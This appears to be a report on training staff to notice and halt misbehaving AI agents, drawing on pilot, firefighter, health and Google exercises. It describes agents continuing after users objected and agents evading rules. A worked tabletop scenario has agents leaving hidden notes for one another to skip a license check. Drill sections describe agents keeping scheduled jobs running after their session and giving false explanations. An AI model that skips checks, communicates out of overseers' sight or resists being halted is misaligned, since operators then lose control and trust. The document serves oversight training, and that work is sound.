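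Several things could explain why most nuclear crews managed while Casner's pilots often struggled. The leaks developed slowly enough for discussion. Each crew had enough people for some to pursue the leak while others kept up with the procedure. They also had plant diagrams in the room. An on-call engineer may have the time, but she often works alone at first, and the best diagram of an agent's connections may be months out of date.

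### Practice without a script

Landman's group published the closest test of a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practiced handling faults in a simulator at Delft. The practice was unpredictable and varied for ten of them and predictable for the rest. The researchers assigned pilots to the groups mostly at random but moved three to keep the groups' experience balanced. The simulated aircraft handled like a light twin-engine propeller plane, a type largely unfamiliar to the pilots.

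If one engine fails on such a plane, the uneven thrust makes it turn and roll to one side. The pilot can correct this with the rudder and other control surfaces, but these lose force as the plane slows, and below about 80 knots they can't hold the plane straight against one engine at full power. Reducing power on the working engine also helps. The experiment depended on this relationship between thrust, speed and control.

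Both groups flew 14 short runs with engine and rudder failures, about half an hour of flying. The pilots with predictable practice learned beforehand which fault was coming and how to respond, then repeated the run. The pilots with varied practice knew only that something would go wrong. They flew the first run of each pair without help and heard the explanation before the second. The researchers also mixed the types of failure for this group and varied the timing of the fault, the side it affected and the weather.

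The main test took place at a different airport in a crosswind. The right engine slowly lost more than half its power, the left engine faltered for three seconds, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Pilots had practiced identifying such failures and compensating for them, but nobody had shown them how to land afterwards. They had to work out that slowing down as usual would make them lose control, and then either keep their speed up or descend steeply with little throttle.

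| Main test | Varied practice | Predictable practice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Yes |
| Throttle at 80 knots (lower was safer) | 19% | 56% | Yes |
| Share of final stage with helpful difference between engine settings | 46% | 18% | Yes |
| Own rating of understanding (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.10 | Yes |
| Own rating of surprise (1–5) | 2.50 | 3.10 | Yes |
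| Own rating of startle (1–5) | 2.10 | 2.65 | No |
| Time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds | No |

Of the eight pilots who missed the runway after predictable practice, four lost control in the air and four came down somewhere else. Three pilots in the predictable-practice group responded to the loss of control by adding throttle, which made it worse. That group had identified the engine failure about as quickly as the varied-practice group, so varied practice mostly improved what pilots did after the diagnosis.

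Varied practice made no detectable difference in two other tests. In one, the speed indicator gradually began to read too low, a fault unrelated to anything the pilots had practiced. Those with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the others took 136, a gap that could easily be chance. The groups also reported similar surprise and identical startle. The other test was a landing with a rudder failure that the researchers announced in advance. Both groups handled the controls more smoothly after practice, and neither improved more than the other.

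Varied practice helped pilots with a new problem that depended on a principle they had practiced, but the experiment showed no sign that it makes people better at surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit, so it is only weak evidence that none exists. The true advantage on the main test may also be well below seven pilots in ten, because the groups were so small.

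The pilots took the tests in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last until an emergency months later. The researchers also changed several things at once, so varied practice may have worked because the faults differed, because the order was mixed, or because pilots had to guess before hearing the answer.

Pilots with varied practice generally took longer to identify the faults during the practice session, so anyone who judged the two methods by that session would have chosen the wrong one. Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, describe an older experiment with the same pattern. In 1979, Shea and Morgan had people learn three hand movements, either one at a time or in random order. Those who learned them one at a time did better during practice, but the random-order group did better on a new task afterwards. Good performance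 in an exercise is therefore poor evidence that staff are ready, and an instructor who wants good scores will be tempted to make the exercise predictable.

### Learning by getting it wrong

Error management training goes further by making mistakes part of the lesson. Learners get basic information about a task, then work on difficult problems without being shown the solution. They will almost certainly make errors, and the trainer tells them in advance to welcome these, typically with an instruction like "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" When someone gets stuck, the trainer repeats the encouragement and prompts them to think about the error, but does not fix it.

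In theory, errors show learners where their mental model is wrong, which they might never discover by only following correct steps. In an earlier experiment, Keith and Frese also found that people trained this way learn to control their frustration and keep checking their progress, and that these habits help explain the better results. Stress makes both harder during a surprise, so there is reason to hope the method would help there too.

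In 2008, Keith and Frese combined 24 studies, with 2,183 participants in total, that compared this method with another kind of training. The method's average advantage was 0.44 standard deviations, which means that a typical learner trained with errors did better than about two-thirds of the comparison group.

The advantage of error training was 0.20 when the test resembled the practice tasks, which Keith and Frese call analogical transfer, and 0.80 when the test required a new solution, which they call adaptive transfer. An advantage of 0.80 puts the typical error-trained learner ahead of nearly four-fifths of learners trained in other ways. Keith and Frese note that direct instruction may work as well and take less time for a job with a short list of known tasks.

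The benefit also appeared only after training. Four studies that measured performance during practice found no advantage. In *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, Keith's dissertation, learners who were taught to avoid errors did better during practice but worse on new tasks than learners trained with errors. General cognitive ability also predicted how well the error-avoiding learners did on the new tasks, but not how well the others did.

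These favorable results come mostly from lessons in word processors, spreadsheets and similar programs. The new tasks were typically harder jobs in the same kind of program, which makes them closer to the pilots' unfamiliar landing than to their false speed reading. Like Landman's experiment, they show transfer within a subject. Only three of the 24 studies taught decision-making, which resembles an operator's work more closely. Their results were 0.33, 0.11 and −0.44, the last favoring the comparison training.

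The 0.80 and 0.20 figures also come from different sets of studies, which may have differed in other ways. The studies with new tasks were smaller, with 536 people in 11 studies. Most participants were students, and no study followed anyone into a job. But nearly all the studies assigned people to training at random, and 11 of the 24 were unpublished, so the average does not rest only on results that journals chose to publish.

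Other research is less favorable to learning through mistakes. *Investigating the Impact of Training on Transfer*, an early report on a set of meta-analyses about complex tasks, found small to moderate benefits from preventing learners' errors and from giving them temporary support, but none from letting them explore. The finding on exploration may not conflict with Keith and Frese, who also found that exploration was not enough and that learners did somewhat better if the trainer encouraged errors as well. The benefit of preventing errors is harder to reconcile with their results. Beginners may need protection from errors until they know enough to learn from them. Later studies of lessons that include errors have generally found better performance afterwards, though some found that the lessons took longer.

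Clear feedback probably matters too. The advantage of training with errors was 0.56 in the 17 studies where learners could see the consequences of their actions, but only 0.19, and could have been zero, in the seven where they could not easily tell whether they had made a mistake. The difference between the two groups of studies fell just short of statistical significance. In one study of database searching, people given step-by-step guidance did much better than those trained with errors. A search always returns something, and a novice may not notice that it missed the best records.

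Operators may be able to learn from mistakes without making them on a live agent that has access to customers' data. Joung and colleagues (2006) gave some firefighters accounts of real incidents that included the commander's errors, and gave others accounts with only successes. Those who had studied the errors later identified more problems in new scenarios. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have published of their own incidents could serve the same purpose if trainers keep the mistakes in.

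### Studies of people supervising agents

Recent research on people who supervise AI agents measures how well they do it but offers little yet on how to train them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an AI agent that wrote code, and some of its work contained defects that produced no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely.

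These people had no reason to be surprised, because nothing they saw contradicted their belief that the code was fine. Visible failures did prompt some of them to look harder, but the effect did not always last. Silent defects are a problem for error management training because it relies on learners discovering their mistakes. An operator who overlooks one gets no sign of the mistake and learns nothing, or learns that a quick look is enough. In such an exercise, someone who knows where the defect is would have to reveal it afterwards, as the researchers did for Landman's pilots after each first run.

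Some failures would happen however well the operator was trained. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 failures in people's dealings with agents. In 60, the problem was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action, because the agent moved too fast or did not pause for approval. In another 42, someone recognized the problem and tried to step in, but this did not restore control. In 25 of those, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. These cases show that a well-trained person also needs time to act and a working way to stop the agent, though the counts do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

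*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI at work. Without that knowledge, it is hard to say what a realistic training exercise should contain.

### What can stand in for physics?

Uneven thrust and low speed affect a given aircraft in the same way every time, so a pilot who understands these effects can work out a landing that no one has taught. Landman's pilots had this advantage, but nobody can give it to an AI operator. Understanding how a machine works also helps with machines simpler than aircraft. In 1984, Kieras and Bovair found that people who learned how a device worked, as well as the steps for using it, did better on new problems with it.

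No one understands equally well why a language model acts as it does. Experienced staff do learn some regularities, for instance that an agent stuck on an impossible task may look for a way around the rules. But these are observations about particular models, and a new model can make them obsolete, as the AI Security Institute found when its judgment about internet access became outdated.

The system around the model is easier to understand than the model itself. An agent needs credentials to change a server and a network connection to reach another one. A scheduled job can keep running after its creator has stopped, and a password that an agent has read is no longer secret. These facts do not depend on the agent's reasons, and they change little from one model to the next. They may be the closest thing AI operators have to the pilots' physics, and varied practice should probably teach these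 facts. Nobody has tested this approach, but Landman's results give some reason to expect it to work for new events that depend on the same facts, and little reason to expect it to work for other events.

For the engineer's team, such practice might present many examples of one idea, that an agent can leave behind something that outlasts it. In one session it would be an hourly job, in another an extra administrator account or a message where the next agent will find it. The operators would not know which to expect, and they would have to say what they thought was happening before the trainer explained. The pilots at Delft knew during practice that something would go wrong, but an engineer reading logs at night first has to decide whether anything has. Some sessions should therefore contain only harmless activity, such as an ordinary backup.

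## What do tabletop exercises teach?

Operators can use tabletop exercises to practice judging odd activity without a live agent, so their mistakes can't break anything. A session takes a few hours of staff time. It is also easy to run badly, because someone can say "I'd cut its access" and never learn that doing it takes an hour.

In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 71% of organizations had run no exercise for AI incidents, and only 3% had mature runbooks for them (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). These exercises would cover leaked data, fraud and employees misusing AI, so even organizations that have held one may never have rehearsed responding to an AI agent acting on its own.

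### How an exercise is built

Planners start by choosing an objective, and they should probably choose only one. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies and placed a single primary aim near the top of their recommendations because it determines most of the other choices. For example, the facilitator can give hints when the aim is to train people, but not when it is to assess them, because hints would distort the results. Most of the exercises in the review nevertheless had several aims.

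The *scenario* is the fictional incident, including a cause that only the organizers know. Chambers and colleagues recommend real names, a realistic time frame and some ambiguity at the start. They also cite a team that, after running about 30 exercises, advised choosing a weakness first, such as confusion over who is in charge, and then writing a scenario to test it. An AI company that starts with an exciting story about a rogue agent may end up rehearsing decisions its staff already make well.

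Participants should play their own roles. In *AgentBnB*, Anwar and Liu (2025) criticize computer security exercises for often making one person play the technical lead, the lawyer and the chief executive in turn. People may also be less willing to make mistakes in front of their superiors. Grouping them with their equals helps, but a group of engineers cannot answer a question that belongs to the legal department. One compromise is to put the senior manager in another room with a phone. The engineer then has to decide whether to call, as she would in a real incident.

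During the session, the facilitator releases injects at set times. An inject may be a mock alert, a message from a customer or a phone call, and it should force a choice. Chambers and colleagues favor narrow questions with a deadline, such as whether to close the schools at this point. In an AI exercise, the facilitator can ask "Do you pause the agent now?", which needs a yes or a no, instead of "How would you approach containment?", which invites a speech. If someone gives a vague answer, such as that security would handle it, the facilitator has to ask who in security, on what number, and what happens if nobody picks up. A second person records each decision, when the group made it and what evidence the group had.

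Afterwards, the group holds a *debrief* to discuss what happened and why. Some organizers hold a "hot" debrief straight away to catch first reactions and a "cold" one a few weeks later, when people have had time to think. The debrief should produce a list of fixes, each with an owner, a date and a way to check that it was done. Organizations often skip this part. Anwar and Liu note that organizers rarely turn lessons into anything permanent, and health services keep rediscovering the same ones in exercises and real emergencies.

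### A worked example: notes for the next agent

A fictional software company uses three agents on its code. The first updates outside libraries and fixes whatever breaks, the second reviews the changes, and the third releases them to customers. Nobody set them up to communicate with one another.

The exercise tests whether staff notice when an explanation no longer fits what they are seeing and get the next decision to someone who can make it. The players are the on-call engineer, the developer responsible for the maintenance agent, the on-call security specialist and the manager who approves releases. The owner of the review agent waits by a phone elsewhere in the building. The incident takes 70 minutes and the debrief takes 50. The scenario is set on a Thursday afternoon.

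| Time | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| 4:10 | A developer finds a comment in a build file telling the "next agent" to skip the license check because it is slow and the result never changes. All tests pass. | Does anyone need to know, and who? |
| 4:25 | A search finds 14 such notes from the past nine days. Ten days ago, the agents' supplier switched on a memory feature that lets an agent keep reminders for its next run. | Close the matter or keep looking? |
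| 4:45 | The supplier says the feature saves reminders in a private store and cannot write to the code. The review agent has also replied to three of the notes. | Halt anything? If so, which agents, and by pausing them or cutting their access? |
| 5:00 | The maintenance agent is halfway through an urgent security patch that a large customer expects by 6:00. The review agent has approved 31 changes since the first note. | Who chooses between the patch and a halt, and do the 31 changes stay in place? |
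| 5:15 | A colleague offers to delete the notes so that no agent can read them again. One contains a link to a public web page outside the company. | Delete the notes, copy them first or leave them? Does anyone outside the company need to hear tonight? |

The third inject rules out the obvious explanation, which is the memory feature. At 4:25, that explanation still fits everything the players know, including the dates and the odd way the notes address the next agent. The facilitator therefore stops after the second inject and asks each player to write down privately what they think is happening, how sure they are and what would change their mind. This keeps players from adopting the most senior person's theory and gives the debrief a more reliable record than their recollections.

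When the supplier's answer arrives, the facilitator watches what people do with their theory. Some will stretch it by suggesting that the feature has a bug. They may be right, but the exercise requires them to stop treating the notes as explained. They don't have to declare that the agents are conspiring. A player who wrote "90% sure" at 4:25 and still acts that way at 4:50 shows the group how hard it can be to let go of an explanation, in a setting where the mistake doesn't harm the company.

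The facilitator also has to adapt the story to the players' decisions. If they have already paused the agents by 5:00, the fourth inject becomes an angry call from the customer about the missing patch. If they let the agents run, the facilitator can report that a fourth note has received a reply.

In the facilitator's file, the maintenance agent began leaving notes after the license check repeatedly timed out. The review agent reads whole files, so it found the notes and answered them, and no attacker was involved. Players can do well without working any of this out, because they have to make most decisions before they could know it.

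For the next team, the organizers should keep the opening and change the cause. In one version, an attacker hid the first note in a public software library. In another, a developer wrote all the notes as a template and forgot about them, so the right outcome is to check and then stand down. The pilots in Landman's study coped better with a new problem after unpredictable practice, which is some reason to vary the cause. Another reason is that staff talk, and by the third session everyone will have heard how the first one ended.

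The facilitator might start the debrief by asking each person when they first doubted the memory feature, what they needed but couldn't get, and who they thought was allowed to pause the review agent. If the players give three different names, the first fix is to settle who has that authority. The notes may also need a fix. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels where possible, but a company can't do that until someone has written down which channels it intends.

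A usable entry on the list of fixes might read, "The platform lead will list the permitted channels by November 15, and security will search the code for any others." An entry like "Improve communication between teams" is not usable, because nobody could say when it was finished.

### Who has rehearsed AI incidents?

On June 13, 2024, CISA held the first exercise in which the federal government and industry rehearsed their response to a security incident involving AI. It lasted four hours, and over 50 specialists from agencies and companies took part, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice for water utilities. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes the scenario as a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, and participants practiced sharing information across organizations.

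In a second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for such cooperation, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Cisco, which took part, drew lessons mainly about working with others. Its *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* stresses sharing information, securing the AI supply chain and holding regular exercises.

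Both exercises now look dated. The first assumed an attack on an AI system, but in the incidents of summer 2026 the AI systems carried out the attacks. Organizations still need to share information when that happens, but someone on shift first has to realize that their own agent is the source.

An exercise from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, comes closer to an operator's position. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes the 60-minute role-play, in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while others are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Like the engineer with her hourly copy, the data scientist has found something odd in a system already in use. But the detector only labels videos, so the players don't have to worry that it will do something else while they talk.

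Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before deployment. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to check whether the plan makes sense to people who did not write it.

Other exercises rehearse decisions that governments, rather than on-call engineers, would make. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington that April, alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium. Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. They had to decide how far to trust the intelligence and what response would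 be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for the situation.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organization RAND urged AI developers to write clear escalation protocols and train on them regularly. They also found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Until companies set one, people in an exercise will spend part of their time working one out, which could be useful if someone records what they decide.

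The AI companies' own exercises are harder to judge. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political backlash after an AI catastrophe. Much of this work is educating members of Congress. That may be sensible for a company's leaders, but it doesn't prepare the person who gets the first alert. OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios," but didn't specify which teams or scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment.

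Official guidance has not yet filled this gap. In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621, which draws on its May workshop and covers gaps in how organizations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. The remaining work listed in NIST's summary includes revising the agency's general guidelines for computer security incidents, exploring new resources to help model developers prepare, and working on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. The list does not include training for the people on shift.

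At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon presented plans for two strands of guidance, one on attacks on AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction. An agent that leaves notes for its colleagues would belong in the second, which has less existing practice to revise.

Most of these exercises therefore prepared people who would join an incident once somebody had recognized it. None of the organizers appears to have published evidence that participants handled a later AI incident better.

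### Satisfaction, flaws found and later performance

Health services have studied their exercises more than anyone else in this area, and participants usually like them. In 2024, several countries ran tabletop exercises about a fictional pandemic. More than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared afterwards, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. But people can enjoy an exercise and feel readier without getting any better at the job, so these ratings are weak evidence of readiness.

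A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues covered 86 studies of health emergency exercises of all kinds. Participants generally gained better knowledge of plans and procedures, a clearer idea of their own and their partners' roles, and more confidence. It was unclear whether these gains lasted or helped in a real emergency, because only a few of the studies examined either question. About three-quarters of the studies came from the United States.

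The 2017 review found that the most common benefit for organizations was discovering gaps in their plans. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, a study of lessons from such exercises, lists typical gaps, including unclear leadership and weak communication about risk. OpenAI's timeline also shows unclear leadership.

Participants in exercises across Asia, the Middle East and Africa gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. An exercise may turn up several real flaws and still miss the important ones, particularly if the people who wrote the scenario also wrote the plan. In the same account, countries that had trained together said the exercises improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic, but they were judging their own performance.

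Research on computer security exercises is more limited. Angafor, Yevseyeva and He (2020), in *Game‐based learning*, reviewed them as a form of training when breaches were rising and skilled responders were scarce. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) surveyed 140 papers and examined 14 in detail. Most of the exercises followed a linear format, and most of the studies did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned.

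In a linear exercise, the next scripted event, or inject, arrives whatever the players decide. A team that halts the AI agent gets the same inject as a team that ignores it, so neither sees the consequences of its choice. Keith and Frese found that learning from errors worked best when people could see what their actions led to, which a linear script doesn't allow.

The card game *Backdoors & Breaches* uses chance to make exercises less predictable. Players investigate a hidden attack by choosing procedures, and a 20-sided die determines whether each one works. At the basic threshold of 11, a sound choice fails half the time, and the players have to think of something else. Anwar and Liu built a browser version in which AI models play the teammates. Four graduate students who tried it said they were more likely to use it than the physical cards. They did so well on the accompanying quiz that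 their scores could not show whether they had learned anything, and a sample of four would have shown little anyway.

#### The Manchester bombing

The best evidence on later performance comes from Manchester, where two exercises happened to take place about two months before a real attack. On March 22, 2017, 108 health workers, mostly commanders, attended a tabletop exercise about a disaster with around 400 casualties. A week later, local services held a second exercise in real time, in which ambulance crews and hospitals carried out their own tasks for 187 simulated casualties of a bombing and shooting at the airport. On May 22, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena and left 116 needing medical treatment.

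Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise beforehand gave higher ratings than the others for how well their training had prepared them, with averages of 3.61 and 3.06. But the two groups rated their own performance almost identically, at 4.06 and 3.94, and about nine in ten people in each group said their main role had been clear.

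The researchers also asked whether each exercise had made a difference on the night. Of the 13 people who attended the tabletop, 5 said it had, compared with 24 of the 28 who attended the real-time exercise. Some of that gap may be due to who attended each event, since the tabletop drew mainly commanders, while most people in the survey had done hands-on work during the response. Among the eight who attended both, three said the tabletop had made a difference and five said the real-time exercise had. That result also favors the real-time exercise, but it could easily be chance.

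Skryabina and colleagues describe their results as "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That overstates the results, because the study relies entirely on people's own accounts, collected about three to seven months later. But the comparison of performance may hide a real benefit, because some people who had missed the exercises said they had relied on colleagues who had attended, which would make the two groups look alike.

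Hospitals had been developing a new plan for distributing casualties, and both exercises tested it. One responder said in an interview that the services would not have dared to use the plan that night without the confidence they gained from the real-time exercise. Others described small problems, including one with blood supplies, that staff had fixed in the weeks between. Much of any benefit therefore seems to have come from a better plan, which also helped people who never attended the exercises.

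The main difficulty in applying the Manchester case to AI operators is that the city's services had practiced for something very like what happened. One responder remarked on how close the casualty numbers in the exercise were to the real ones. The case shows that people value rehearsing an event they can foresee, but it gives little information about events nobody has imagined.

The real-time exercise used the Emergo Train System, a low-fidelity simulation in which staff move magnetic figures of patients around on boards. A review of such methods, *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025), found that they offer many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises at much lower cost. If time pressure and doing one's own job matter more than realistic surroundings, a tabletop exercise could include both. In the notes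 example, the facilitator could run the scenario in real time and have the engineer write the actual message to her manager.

### Debriefs and experts' reasons

Evidence for the debrief is stronger than evidence for the exercise itself. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples totaling 2,136 people. Those who debriefed outperformed those who did not by 0.67 standard deviations, or roughly 25%. In 2021, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found an average gain of 0.79 standard deviations across 61 studies, close to the advantage of error training on new tasks.

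These figures do not apply directly to tabletop exercises. People in such studies had typically done something first, such as treating a simulated patient or flying a mission, so they had results to discuss. After a tabletop, players can discuss only what they said they would have done, which is another reason to make them commit to written answers during the session. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found larger effects when the debrief matched what the researchers later measured, for example when a team discussed its work together and was then scored as a team. If the discussion drifts from the license check to the company's hiring problems, the debrief will probably help less.

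A debrief also depends on having someone in the room who knows what a good answer looks like. ShadowBox is a training method for situations where no expert can attend. Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer, devised it, and the psychologist Gary Klein developed it further. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points, where they rank a handful of options and write down their reasons. They then see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options, and why, and note what the experts saw that they had missed.

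At 4:25 in the example, an engineer might have to rank four options: close the matter, keep searching, message the agent's owner or pause the agent. She may find that she and the panel chose the same action for different reasons. Perhaps she chose to keep searching out of curiosity, while an expert chose it because the memory feature had never written to the code before. The expert's reason would help her with other incidents. She could do the whole exercise alone in half an hour.

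In a 2016 evaluation with American military personnel, Klein and Joseph Borders found that ShadowBox training brought people's rankings closer to the experts'. Closer agreement is an improvement only if the experts' judgment is sound. Fire services have officers who have attended thousands of fires, but hardly anyone has handled more than a few serious incidents with AI agents, and hindsight may bias the judgment of those who have. A company could still collect rankings from staff who dealt with the 2026 incidents. If they disagree, it should show trainees the different rankings instead of averaging them into one correct answer.

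### False confidence

Critics of tabletop exercises worry that talking about a response makes people believe they can carry it out. For example, a group might agree to cut an agent's access and leave reassured, without discovering that the step would fail because the on-call engineer lacks permission or because two of the agents share a credential.

Some evidence supports this. The 2017 review reports greater confidence among the gains from exercises, but few of its studies examined whether exercises improved the response to real emergencies. In Manchester, people who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared but did not rate their performance any higher. Skryabina and colleagues also cite earlier work in which hands-on exercises exposed errors that discussion had missed.

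Defenders reply that tabletop exercises are meant to find gaps, so a good one should leave people less comfortable. There is a little support for this from Manchester too, where 86% of those who had taken part in exercises said the response to the bombing had revealed limitations in the plans, compared with 64% of the rest. If the exercises had made people overconfident, they would presumably have noticed fewer problems, although those who attended may already have known the plans better.

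A tabletop exercise is useful only if it finds gaps and someone closes them. A company that holds one each year, gets high satisfaction ratings and finds nothing to fix has good reason to suspect a flaw in the scenario. If the same fix is listed two years in a row, staff have mainly learned that listed fixes can be ignored.

None of these studies measured false confidence directly, by comparing what people said they could do with what they then did. An AI company could easily do this. Before the debrief ends, the facilitator would ask each player how long it would take to pause all three agents and who has the permissions to do it. The next morning, someone would try it on a test system and send everyone the actual time and who had the permissions.

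## How do drills with simulated anomalies work, and do they improve responses?

In a drill, people carry out the response that they only describe in a tabletop exercise. Organizers can stage a fault in a simulator, or they can break something in a live system with or without warning the responders. Faults in live systems test more of what happens in a real incident, but they can also cause damage.

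### From simulators to live faults

In a simulator session, staff know that the system is a stand-in. In *EduSOC*, Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe a simulator they built for computer security students. It produces a stream of alerts, some of them false, and searchable logs. Students can also question AI models that play colleagues in other departments. Each model has only the findings its department would have, and instructions not to reveal whether an alert is genuine. Fifty students reported more confidence after a 90-minute session, but knowledge gains varied among the three classes, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

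In Google's "Wheel of Misfortune" drill, a person acts as the simulator, so no software is needed. *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, Google's training guide for the engineers who keep its services running, explains the format. At a weekly meeting, the host picks two engineers to be on call and announces an alert, sometimes based on an old outage that newer staff missed. The engineers say what they would check or change, and the host tells them what they would see. The host also plays any other team they call. The pair spends 30 to 60 minutes looking for the cause while colleagues watch. The drill resembles a tabletop exercise, except that the engineers have to ask for each piece of evidence.

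When organizers announce a fault in advance, staff can work on real equipment at a time that suits everyone. Google recommends borrowing a set of servers that isn't handling customers' requests and sending it artificial traffic. Every quarter, its search team holds an exercise called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" The engineers predict how the system will react, damage it step by step and compare the results with their predictions. They regularly find new bugs this way.

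Google also breaks its own systems without notice. Its Disaster Recovery Testing program, or DiRT, began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Communications of the ACM's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes how it grew. At first, teams ran safe tests of their own services, and the wider disaster was imaginary. Later, organizers simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data center near Google's headquarters. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but the organizers had disconnected the headquarters too.

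Many of the failures involved people and paperwork. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, which revealed that the line could hold only 40. In another test, data center staff had to buy diesel for the generators but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

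These are good reasons to hold drills, though they don't show that Google's engineers became better at handling unfamiliar faults. The program has also caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google therefore has a technical team review each test and requires a plan for reversing it. A service that engineers already know would fail can be exempted, because breaking it would teach them nothing. Experts in a central command center watch all the tests and step in when one goes wrong. Few AI companies could spare hundreds of people for several days, as Google does, but any of them could start with harmless tests.

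### The Apollo 11 rehearsal

A few weeks before the first Moon landing in July 1969, flight controllers in Houston practiced the descent in a simulation. Dick Koos, who ran it, gave them a computer alarm they didn't recognize. Steve Bales, who monitored the landing computer, and his deputy Jack Garman consulted the manual and found that the computer was overloaded. Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019) reports that they decided the only safe response was to abort, because the computer in charge of the landing had an unknown error. The flight director, Gene Kranz, accepted their advice.

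Koos told them in the debrief that aborting had been a mistake, because the computer had kept its critical data and everything else was working. Kranz then ordered Bales and Garman to go through every possible computer error and decide which ones required an abort. Garman wrote the answers by hand on a sheet, Monash Lens reports.

*Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call* recounts that during the real descent, the computer raised a "1202" alarm and Neil Armstrong asked what it meant. Garman recognized the alarm from his list, Bales told Kranz that the landing could continue, and it did.

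The rehearsal helped because it turned an unanticipated alarm into an anticipated one. The controllers got it right only once they had a rule, so we can't tell from the story how they would have handled a fault missing from Garman's sheet. They also had Koos, who understood the computer well enough to tell them that their cautious answer was wrong. Without such an expert, trainers at an AI company would have to judge whether a decision was reasonable given what the staff knew at the time.

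### How to stage an AI anomaly safely

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and simulations for control incidents in one sentence of their October 2026 guidance. It mentions detection, response, recovery and reporting, but leaves each organization to decide how to run the drills. If any AI developer has measured how its own staff perform in such drills, the results are not widely known.

Drills for staff can use simulated misbehavior because it only has to look real to the people responding. Telling a real agent to misbehave would be realistic but, after the escapes of summer 2026, reckless. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems to attack an organization's own controls only if actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

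The simplest substitute is an edited log of a real incident, replayed through the dashboards staff normally use. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* recommends re-creating past incidents for practice. Organizers first have to remove working passwords, customer data and any names that would reveal what happened. They should also remove text that an AI model could treat as an instruction if an engineer pastes the log into it.

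However, a recording doesn't change when the engineer acts. If the engineer cuts the agent's access at 2:10, the log will still show it copying files at 2:15. Organizers can stop the replay or prepare a second ending, but a replay is better for practicing how to notice and report an anomaly than how to halt the agent.

To practice halting an agent, staff need an opponent that responds to what they do. A person or a scripted program can play the agent in an isolated copy of the company's systems. In a drill about the engineer's hourly copy, a script would repair a few tests, copy a folder of fake configuration files to a second machine and schedule the job that refreshes them. Another script could restore the job if she deletes it while the program that created it is still running. A script can act as fast as an agent, but a person is better at answering her questions, perhaps with a confident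 but false explanation.

The copy should contain only fake credentials, have no connection to the internet or the company's real systems, and shut down on a timer. Someone should check these safeguards before each drill. But an isolated copy can differ from the original, as Google's organizers warn, so a halt that works in the copy may fail in the real system. The company should test the real control separately, on a harmless agent and at an announced time.

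### Timing the response and calling it off

Organizers should start the clock when staff could first have seen a sign of trouble, which may be some time after the script starts. They can then record four results:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first visible sign until someone remarks on it or looks into it |
| Time to report | From noticing until someone with authority to act confirms that they have the message |
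| Time to halt | From noticing until all the activity has stopped, including scheduled jobs and other agents |
| Evidence saved | The share of records on a list written beforehand that still exist at the end |

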